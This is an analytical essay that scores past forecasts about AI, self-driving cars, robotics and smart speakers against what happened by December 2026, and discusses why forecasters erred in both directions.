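The 2018 and 2025 predictions score equally well if partial hits get half credit, but the 2018 predictions did nearly twice as well if only full hits count. Giving partial hits full credit would raise the overall rate to 67%, so the same 69 predictions can score anywhere from 48% to 67% depending on how partial hits are counted. The editors grade their own work and advise readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

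They also object to comparing their rate with a coin flip, because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. This objection is reasonable. With half credit, they did better on products and company behaviour (75%) than on investment (38%), though the investment figure is based on only four predictions.

Gartner's 71% also does not show how well calibrated its analysts were. If they had given each of the 400 assumptions from 1992 a probability of 0.7, as they did with some predictions in the 2000s, their calibration would have been almost perfect. But if clients had treated the assumptions as near certainties, about a quarter of their plans would have rested on misplaced confidence.

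### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

The best comparison comes from a survey that asked many people for probabilities on precisely worded questions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. Those who replied had slightly less experience on average than those who did not.

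The survey described 32 milestones, including folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker, and showed each one to a random group of at least 24 respondents. Some gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, the shortest being ten years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

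The survey's dates are much less exact than they look, because respondents often gave inconsistent answers when asked when a milestone would have an even chance of being reached and when asked how likely it was within a set number of years. One milestone was a song good enough to reach the American top forty. The typical respondent expected an even chance of this in ten years when asked for a date, but gave only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely it was within ten years.

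Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the first group's forecasts in February 2023. He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been met and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It worsened to 0.27 when he lengthened every predicted timeline by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 when he shortened them all by the same factor. He concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate.

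The researchers were accurate about the number of milestones, but their score of 0.21 (lower is better) shows little skill at picking which ones. Someone who expected nine but had no idea which nine could have given every milestone a 28% chance and scored 0.22. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, though the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers did better than that average, so they knew something about the order in which the milestones would be reached.

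Levermore's method probably made the respondents look worse than they were. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, he counted their forecast for the scoring date as 10%, though they must have meant something higher. Six milestones that he counted at 10% had been met by 2023, and these six account for more than two thirds of the total penalty. Most of them involved language, speech or computer code.

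Levermore also cautioned that his verdicts were partly subjective, and he thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He added that he could see only what laboratories had made public, while the survey asked what they could do if they tried. For example, the researchers had given AI an even chance of beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by 2019. Levermore found that this had still not happened in 2023, but perhaps no laboratory cared enough to do it.

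### The same milestones in December 2026

The survey's ten-year mark passed in mid-2026, and respondents had given 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being met by then. Levermore's ten, plus the mathematics contest and the road race in the table below, bring the number met to twelve. Today's chatbots surely also translate as well as an amateur and write a good high-school essay, which makes at least fourteen. The total could be higher, because the other milestones need rechecking.

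| Milestone | Date of an even chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Early 2050 | Met, about 24 years early |
| Routinely and independently produce publishable mathematics, including choosing the theorems | Late 2059 | Partly met, over 30 years early |
| Write simple programs in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
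| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Met on pace, about two years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker | Start of 2022 | Not met, nearly five years late so far |

The largest errors were in mathematics. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company's program attempted the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, and solved all twelve problems, eight of them within the time limit. Someone who counts only the problems solved in time might not consider this a match for the best students. But by August 2026 another program had solved all 672 problems in a collection drawn from the contest, at an average cost of about $74 each, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*.

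In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that they had checked it with several programs. The result goes far beyond what the survey's wording required, except that the survey's wording also required a machine to work alone and choose its own theorems. Claude worked with Alpöge on a hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859.

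A humanoid robot won a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. In August another robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*.

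Folding clothes has taken much longer. A shirt changes shape whenever a robot touches it, so the robot has to keep working out how the cloth is lying and where to grip it. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese news report, found in August that some robots still needed several minutes per garment and could fail on unfamiliar clothes. The best result came on 4 December from the American company Sunday, whose robot folded 1,860 garments in 20 homes that were new to it and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time (周, 2026, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*). That is strong evidence of reliability, but the company did not give the robot's speed, and the survey's milestone requires the pace of a shop worker.

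The researchers expected a machine to fold shirts 28 years before one could match the best students at mathematics, but the mathematics came first. Their total looked right in 2023 partly because errors like these cancelled out. Levermore had already noticed a milder version of this pattern, in which text and code advanced faster than forecast while robotics and games advanced more slowly.

### Elon Musk's dates

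*How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, a study by Greenberg and M. for the reasoning website Clearer Thinking, covers a larger sample of one executive's forecasts. They searched social media, news stories and interviews for predictions by Musk whose deadlines had passed, leaving out trivial ones and any he could easily make true himself. Seven of the 43 predictions they found (16%) came true on time, including two of the 17 about Tesla and cars.

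Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for a date with a 50% chance, so half his predictions should come true early and half late. This makes him one of the few executives whose calibration anyone can check. About one in six of the things he gives an even chance happen on time. A listener who gave every prediction a 16% chance would have had a better Brier score (0.14) than one who accepted his 50% (0.25).

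Greenberg and M. admit that Musk's failed predictions may be easier to find than his successful ones, because journalists enjoy reporting the failures. They published an early version of their work and asked readers to send in any predictions it lacked. Thousands of people saw it, and the results hardly changed. Musk may also set early dates to push his staff. If so, a missed date could still have served its purpose inside the company, though it would mislead customers just as much.

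He is not the reason for the executives' poor showing in the tally. Without his two forecasts, the others got two of eleven right.

### Forty technologies picked by a magazine

Evidence about the press is older and less direct. In 2001, *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began choosing sets of ten technologies that it said would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk looked up market sizes, mostly for 2015, for the 40 picks of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017). Four had sales of more than $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. Seven were too vague for him to find any figures. The magazine never picked smartphones, cloud computing or social networks, all of which took off after 2003.

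Funk blames the editors' reliance on university researchers, who thought first of subjects on which people in their own field were publishing papers. Many of the picks, such as "metabolomics", sound more like research disciplines than products. The four successes all benefited from cheaper chips or faster internet connections, and so did the products that the magazine missed.

Sales are a crude measure of impact, and Funk chose his list of missed technologies after they had succeeded, which makes any forecaster look bad. Two of the magazine's picks, natural language processing in 2001 and universal translation in 2004, now look like good guesses about the direction of AI, although "soon" was wrong in any ordinary sense. Funk found a market of $1 billion to $5 billion for the first and excluded the second as too vague. The study covers a single magazine and a period that ended almost a decade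 before the forecasts in the tally, so it is weak evidence about AI reporting in 2016.

### Brooks's record outside driving

Brooks also made predictions about robots, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. When he reviewed them all eight years later, he thought they had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

Brooks's best-known success is his prediction that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that it would be something someone was already working on and had published papers about. Large language models became the big thing in 2023, and Google's paper on the transformer had come out in June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

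A strict scorer would give him only half credit for this prediction. He predicted something beyond deep learning, but language models are very large deep-learning networks, as his own description of them shows. Nothing replaced deep learning before 2023, so his earliest date holds, but his claim that a successor would emerge by 2027 looks likely to fail.

When he says he was too optimistic, he means that he had hoped for faster progress, not that his prediction was wrong. He had said that a robot able to carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2025. By January 2026 he had seen nothing like it, so the prediction is formally correct. He is harder on himself here than the wording requires, which is rare among people who grade their own forecasts.

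He also chose his questions carefully. At the end of 2017 he nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided he knew too little about it. That was sensible, but nobody would have known he had almost made a wrong forecast if he had not mentioned it.

His misses were mostly cases of rapid growth. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his list and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase he calls very surprising. The growth of Waymo's service in San Francisco also surprised him. Expecting delays worked well for robots and cars, but in mathematics it would have led to even larger errors than the researchers made.

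### Incentives, expertise or the question

People who gain from early dates seemed to give them. Of the 28 misses in the tally, 25 expected too much too soon. The researchers in the 2016 survey, who answered confidentially and had nothing to sell, missed in both directions. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a broader study, found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

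Two forecasts about self-driving taxis allow a close comparison. NuTonomy, a company founded by MIT researchers, promised services in ten cities by 2020. Brooks, a former MIT professor with no taxi service to promote, said that ten American cities would have one no earlier than 2025. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026. The forecasters had similar knowledge but different interests, though Brooks also wrote more than a year later, when the difficulties were clearer.

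The tally also exaggerates the bias towards early dates. If someone said in 2016 that something would take until 2040, the forecast is not due yet and does not count, even if it has already happened. Forecasts that were far too cautious are therefore mostly missing. Incentives also cannot explain Hinton's forecast, because he was not selling software to hospitals.

Expertise explains less. Hinton was wrong despite being a leading expert on image recognition, and machine-learning researchers were decades out on what machine learning would do in mathematics. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' answers varied with the region where they had studied, but not with their seniority or how often their work was cited. The combined forecast was 30 years for experts who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied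 in North America, and these can't both be right.

Experts may still be good at predicting whether something will happen. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts drawn from experts had the highest share of events that eventually occurred, while quantitative methods did best on timing. Hinton and the magazine's advisers are examples, since computers did become good at reading images and handling language.

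Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, with shorter-term forecasts more accurate. The tally does not show this advantage. Its correct forecasts that something would happen had horizons of three to five years, while Musk's shorter-term promises, for 2015 and 2017, both failed. A shorter deadline makes a forecast safer only if the forecaster also predicts less change.

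The questions forecasters answered explain the results best. Two analyst firms and a consultancy, for example, made much the same error about smart speakers. Whether a forecast predicted change or delay matters more than whether it concerned capability, deployment, adoption or the market. Of the 38 scored forecasts, six were that something would not happen before a given date, and five of those were right. The other 32 were that something would happen, and only five of those (16%) were right.

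Five of the six forecasts of delay came from Brooks, so the tally can't fully separate his judgement from the form of his predictions. But the form matters a lot on its own. With the same knowledge of cars it had in 2016, Ford would have been right if it had predicted that it would not have a high-volume self-driving vehicle in commercial operation before 2022.

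## Which kinds of reasoning went wrong

Most of the forecasters' reasons for expecting so much change so soon were true. Cars had driven themselves in tests, and people were buying smart speakers. The forecasts failed because they also depended on other assumptions, usually unstated, that turned out to be false. Few forecasters published their full reasoning, so in some cases we can only infer it from the evidence they cited.

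### From a demonstration to daily service

NuTonomy began giving test rides in Singapore in August 2016 and promised a taxi service there by 2018. The hardest situations a car will meet in service are usually too rare to turn up in a test, so a successful test doesn't by itself show that most of the work is done.

Suppose a self-driving car gets into trouble on average once every 1,000 miles. It has about a 99% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without a problem (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). A fleet of such cars driving 100,000 miles a day would get into trouble about 100 times a day. To prevent these failures, engineers have to deal with many rare situations, each of which causes only a few of them. A ten-mile demonstration would look almost the same before and after that work.

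Deaths are so rare that even years of testing reveal little about them. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so the death rate per mile, F, was 0.0000000109. A car with the same rate has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that the car's true rate is no higher, a tester needs enough miles without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

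n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Stronger claims need far more driving:

| What the tester wants to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
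| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | About 500 years |
| The rate is 5% lower than for human drivers | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, none fatal. Ordinary drivers would have had an almost 99% chance of covering the same distance without a death, so the lack of deaths was hardly evidence that the cars were safe.

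Waymo's cars reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026, almost exactly RAND's minimum. At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died over that distance with human drivers. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and reports about three, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious-injury crashes, which are much more common than fatal ones, but it does not settle whether they have fewer fatal crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

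The calculation explains why forecasters could learn so little from a good demonstration, but not why driverless taxis came late, since Waymo opened its service in 2020, long before it had this much evidence. An event that happens once every million miles would have turned up about once in Google's first six years of testing. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, enough to meet such an event about four times. Even so, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it impossible to find every rare case on the road. The company also uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what its car does.

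Inferring from a demonstration that a product will follow can work, as Google's correct forecast of a public self-driving service by 2020 shows. After its 2015 demonstration in Austin, the company allowed about five years to handle rare situations, and it reduced their number by starting in a few suburbs of Phoenix. Demonstrations are also a better guide for products whose mistakes do little harm, such as a speaker that is still worth having if it plays the wrong song once a day.

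### From money and promises to an arrival date

In 2016, IHS Automotive raised its forecast of self-driving car sales, and its analyst Jeremy Carlson told the Associated Press that the new figures reflected the large sums companies were investing. *Insider Q&A* (Durbin, 2016) gave three examples: GM had bought a software company in San Francisco, and Uber and Google were testing cars on public roads. GM has since closed the company it bought, Cruise, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, so only Google's programme survives.

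Investment shows that companies expect a return. To predict a date from it, a forecaster must also assume that investors know how much work remains and that more money will get it done sooner. Carlson named public acceptance and regulation as the two main obstacles, neither of which concerns whether self-driving cars would work. IHS's forecast for 2025 was at least about 40 times too high, probably because so few companies had a car that could drive safely without a human driver.

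Many other forecasts in 2016 agreed with IHS's, but they were not independent. Arthur D. Little's *Take off or trough?* reports that Ford, GM and Volkswagen all predicted driverless cars by 2020 or sooner, although Ford's best-known promise was for 2021. The carmakers were watching one another, and analysts treated the carmakers' plans as evidence. A board might then approve more spending because an analyst had forecast a large market, and the analyst could cite that spending in the next forecast.

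The effect of shared evidence can be large. Suppose the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move together perfectly. Their ten forecasts are then worth only about as much as 1.2 independent ones:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

Averaging ten forecasts would cut the typical error by about two thirds if their errors were independent, but by only about a tenth if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. The 0.8 is invented, since nobody has measured the correlation for self-driving car forecasts, though nearly all the executives did miss in the same direction.

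Company spending was a better guide to the spread of smart speakers. Amazon sold most of its Echo devices at cost, and American ownership rose from 7% to 36% in six years. Forecasters who expected rapid growth were right about the direction and roughly right about the amount. A company can cut prices as soon as it decides to lose money, but it may not know when the engineers it hires will solve a technical problem.

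### From one task to a whole job

Hinton expected computers to read medical images better than radiologists and concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Whether the second claim follows from the first depends on how much of the job consists of reading images and on how fast demand for radiologists' work grows. If a program removes a share s of the work while demand grows by a share g, then:

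Workers needed = workers before × (1 + g) × (1 − s)

Hospitals need fewer radiologists only if s, the share of radiologists' work that a program removes, is greater than g ÷ (1 + g), where g is the growth in caseloads. With caseloads up by 25%, a program had to remove more than 20% of the work. Halving the time that hospital radiologists spend on images would have removed only 18%.

People mistakenly assume that an AI system that does one task well can also do related tasks, because the same inference usually works for people. Someone who can read a chest X-ray expertly can almost certainly also explain it to a surgeon and notice if the scan shows the wrong patient. Brooks calls the mistake confusing performance with competence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, considers this and three other errors that Brooks describes particularly relevant to today's AI.

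Some forecasters predicted that robots would replace workers without any demonstration that robots could do the work. In a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks attacked a claim that the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He counted no robots working in those jobs and no realistic demonstrations of any. The forecast is not due yet and may still come true, but there was little basis for it in 2017.

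Gartner also reasoned from tasks to a whole role in its "robo-boss" forecast, which came true. Uber had organised its drivers' work so that a supervisor had little to do except assign trips and collect ratings. This inference is safer when a company can redesign the job around the tasks, which is much easier for a new taxi business than for a hospital.

### From a short run of growth to a constant rate

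Ng's forecast that voice and images would make up half of all searches came with a condition, that progress continued at its current rate. The share had to grow by about 38% a year for five years. Many products grow this fast while they are new, then slow down as they run out of new customers or reach the limit of what their makers can supply. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

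y(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Here y₀ is the starting level, K is the ceiling, r sets the early growth rate and t is time. While y is much smaller than K, the curve is almost identical to growth at a constant rate. The growth rate is r × (1 − y ÷ K), so it falls to half of r when the product reaches half its ceiling.

A recent forecast about Waymo shows how little we can infer from the early points. In 2025, eWeek noted that Waymo's weekly rides had grown 25-fold in two years and calculated that they could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. The table compares growth at a constant rate with two S-shaped curves, all passing through the same figures for May 2023 and April 2025.

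| Date | Constant growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 million | S-curve with a ceiling of 600,000 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 54,000 | 54,000 | 64,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 1.0 million | 950,000 | 470,000 | – |
| November 2026 | 3.6 million | 2.7 million | 560,000 | Over 500,000 |

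Projecting constant growth to November 2026 gives a figure about seven times too high. The curve with the lower ceiling fits well, but we know to choose that ceiling only because we have the November figure. In April 2025, both ceilings fit the data equally well. Waymo plans to enlarge its fleet, so it may not be near a ceiling now, and growth could speed up again.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has defended forecasts of continuing exponential growth by arguing that, although any one technology follows an S-curve, a new one will take over when it levels off. Luu, a programmer who graded well-known futurists' predictions, found that 7% of a published list of Kurzweil's had come true, although an admirer had claimed 86% for the same list. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would grow by more than a year every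 year. Luu put the actual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so Kurzweil started with too high a rate and then expected it to rise.

Luu mainly criticizes Kurzweil for looking at the shape of a curve without asking what produced it. Kurzweil expected computers to improve at an ever faster rate. Engineers who made chips already knew why the recent pace could not last, and lecturers were discussing the reasons in undergraduate courses.

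Extrapolation can be a reasonable method. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones. High growth rates also sometimes last; Brooks calculates that the running total of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, and Ng's forecast required the same rate for five. But SpaceX could create much of the demand for launches itself, whereas Baidu could not make people talk to their phones. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches, many of which carried satellites for its internet service.

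### From owning a device to using it

OC&C expected about half of British homes to have a smart speaker by 2022 and voice shopping to be worth billions. The ownership forecast was fairly close, but the shopping forecast was not. Forecasting sales requires an estimate of how much the average owner will spend, and early owners are a poor guide to that because the keenest people buy first.

OC&C surveyed smart speaker owners in December 2017, when about a tenth of British homes had one. A sales forecast based on early buyers will be too high if later buyers order less often. Suppose the first 10% of homes to buy a speaker order something through it once a month, and the next 30% do so once a year. The average across all owners is then 3.75 orders a year. A forecaster who surveyed only the first group would expect 12, so the sales forecast would be 3.2 times too high even if the ownership forecast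 were right.

Most surveys of business AI count a firm as a user however little its staff use the technology. A supplier that charges for each use therefore can't estimate its revenue from the number of firms that report using AI.

Smart speaker ownership predicted use quite well for the things people bought the speakers to do. A forecast that millions of homes would play music by voice, for example, would have come true. Forecasters went wrong when they assumed that people who bought a device for one purpose would soon use it for another that mainly benefited the seller.

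### From today's method to the next one

Gartner forecast that 30% of web browsing would happen without a screen by 2020. It had the Echo and Google Home in mind and expected people to use these existing products much more. When far better assistants arrived, most people typed to them and read the answers on a screen.

Forecasters in other fields also expected better versions of the products they knew. In radiology, they expected more programs that each detected one disease. Business forecasters added up the value of hundreds of separate uses of AI, as if each would need its own product. Hardly anyone expected a single program trained mainly to predict text to write essays and code, suggest diagnoses and help prove theorems.

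The forecasts were too high for particular products, such as voice shopping and IBM's Watson, and often too low for general ability. For example, the researchers in the 2016 survey put success on the Putnam mathematics contest about 24 years too late. They may have been estimating how long it would take to build a program for mathematics, but the advance came largely from programs built for language.

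Self-driving cars went through the same change. Waymo says the industry once used separate programs to detect pedestrians, track cars and recognize when a light turned green. Its engineers found these programs hard to maintain as the service grew, so they replaced them with fewer, larger models, which improve with more data and computing power much as language models do. Someone who had estimated in 2015 how long the separate programs would take to perfect would have based the forecast on an approach that Waymo later replaced.

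Brooks answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming, because he expected a big new idea in AI but did not know what it would be. A careful outsider could not have predicted much more than that. Google's paper on the transformer had been public for six months when he made his list, but a retailer or a hospital could not have learned from it what to expect.

Betting on general ability would not have been reliable either. Arthur D. Little cites a 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a machine would have a person's general intelligence within three to eight years. Pessimists also judge new products by old ones. When the iPhone came out in 2007, *PC Magazine* called it deeply flawed and expected sales to plummet after a good start, but Apple has since sold more than two billion iPhones.

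Some methods do last. Like Google's test cars in 2015, Waymo's cars still combine cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and use detailed maps. People who said then that driverless taxis would need all this equipment were right about Waymo, though the software that interprets the signals has changed almost completely.

### Why experts were so sure

Forecasters who used any of these inferences could still have allowed for error by giving a wide range, but most gave a single date or figure. When technology experts do give ranges for future costs and performance, the true value too often falls outside them. People in general make their ranges too narrow, and ranges they are 80% sure of typically contain the true value only 30% to 40% of the time.

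Knowing more about a subject may make forecasters more optimistic. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, describes Tichy's analysis of two large surveys of technology experts, in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. The top group may have chosen their field because they believed in it, or may have seen how to solve the technical problems and given less thought to everything else. Hinton's remark that his conclusion was "completely obvious" fits the second explanation well.

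Quick feedback seems to help forecasters. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* contrasts overconfident forecasters with two well-calibrated groups, weather forecasters and members of the Good Judgment Project, a team that did exceptionally well in a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence agency. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts the state of radiology in five years has to wait five years for a single result. Funk suggests that *Technology Review*'s editors did badly because it took so long to find out which of their chosen technologies had succeeded.

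One proposed remedy combines the judgements of technical experts with those of people who know about public policy and how technologies spread, over several rounds. This should make forecasters consider obstacles outside the laboratory. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who had no help. A simpler technique is to ask for the low and high ends of a range separately, so that people have to think of reasons for each. When people give ranges they are 80% sure contain the truth, this technique can raise the share that do to nearly 60%.

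Wider ranges are better only if they contain more of the actual results, and a range can be too wide to use. The briefings would also have helped some forecasters of the 2010s more than others. Hinton might have given a more cautious answer if a hospital manager had explained who pays for a scan and who must sign the report. IHS's analyst had already thought about regulators and customers, but he needed an engineer to tell him how often the cars still failed.

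### Overestimating the short run, underestimating the long run

People often explain failed forecasts with the American forecaster Roy Amara's saying that we expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks called GPS a great example. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help guide weapons, and even the armed forces took years to accept them. Now delivery drivers and hikers depend on them.

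The first half of the saying fits the scored forecasts well, since nearly all the forecasts that missed were for too much too soon, and most of them had deadlines within about five years. The 2016 survey of researchers gives some support to the second half. The researchers were too optimistic about two milestones they expected within six years (folding laundry and winning at *Angry Birds*) and too pessimistic about three they expected to take more than a decade (running 5 km and the two in mathematics).

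But that pattern would appear even if the researchers had no bias. In 2026, we can score a milestone they expected in 2050 only if it came early. The count leaves out milestones that will arrive decades after their predicted dates, and we won't know how many there are until those dates have passed.

The saying is also too vague to be proved wrong, because the short run and the long run have no set length. Of two nine-year forecasts, Tractica's for business AI revenue in 2024 was far too low, and IHS's for self-driving car sales in 2025 was far too high. Someone who believes the saying can call nine years the long run in the first case and the short run in the second. If a technology never catches on, they can say the long run hasn't arrived yet.

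Brooks thinks people misjudge the delays because they wrongly assume that research ideas, hype, large deployments and changes to the whole economy all move at the same speed. A forecaster can check this with dates. The research paper behind language models came out in 2017, and public excitement began about five and a half years later. Three years after that, only about a quarter of American adults used a chatbot every day.

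If the saying means that technologies usually surpass expectations in the end, there is evidence against it. Ten to 14 years after *Technology Review* chose 40 technologies, 14 of them still had sales of less than $100 million. People tend to quote the saying about successes such as GPS and seldom mention these 14.

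## Judging a forecast about AI made today

Nearly all the failed forecasts in the tally promised too much too soon, but since 2022 many forecasts have missed in the opposite direction. Marking down every new forecast about AI is therefore not a reliable way to correct for error.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

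| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Ratio error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | 0.34 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | 0.43 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | 0.58 |
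| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | 0.70 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | 0.90 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the other forecasters on both tests, so his errors were smaller. But his timing favours his conclusion, because in October 2026 we can already tell if a forecast for the end of the year was too low, but not yet if it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. He had also argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that the doubters were wrong.

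A study that began in 2022 avoids the problem of timing. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters for probabilities on 172 questions, 38 of which have come due. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

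The same people were much too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. Machines removed 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

Forecasters have raised their expectations of AI since then, though perhaps not by enough. One common measure of AI's ability is the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still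 open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Errors were largest in mathematics, as in the 2016 survey of researchers. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize) was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or give substantial help, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

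### Why the errors changed direction

The forecasts of the 2010s were mostly about products in use, while many recent ones are about test scores. A company can raise a test score by training a better model, without waiting for customers. Someone who wants to remove carbon dioxide from the air has to build a plant and find a buyer, and a taxi company has to buy cars and get permission to run them. This would explain how the same group of people could underestimate progress on AI tests and overestimate progress in green technology.

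Forecasters also misjudged the rate of progress. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought too much in percentage points. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test and 4% six months later. Someone who adds two points every six months will expect 10% after another 18 months, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%.

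Incentives may matter too, since members of forecasting panels have nothing to sell. Superforecasters built their records largely on political events, where predictions of little change are usually right. The same habit would make their forecasts too low for a quantity that doubles every few months.

Revenue could also exceed the forecasts without much change at ordinary firms. Gartner (2026) expected $2.59 trillion of AI spending this year, 55% of it on infrastructure such as servers and chips. It said technology companies and the largest cloud providers had driven most of the spending so far, while other organisations showed "limited appetite" for using AI to make disruptive changes.

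The evidence that deployment forecasts have also become too low is much weaker. People used AI for more of their work than most forecasters expected, but the difference was small (5.7% against 4%). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities in their own scenario, many of them about ability rather than use, had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At those speeds, something they expected in two years would take 2.7 to 3.1 years.

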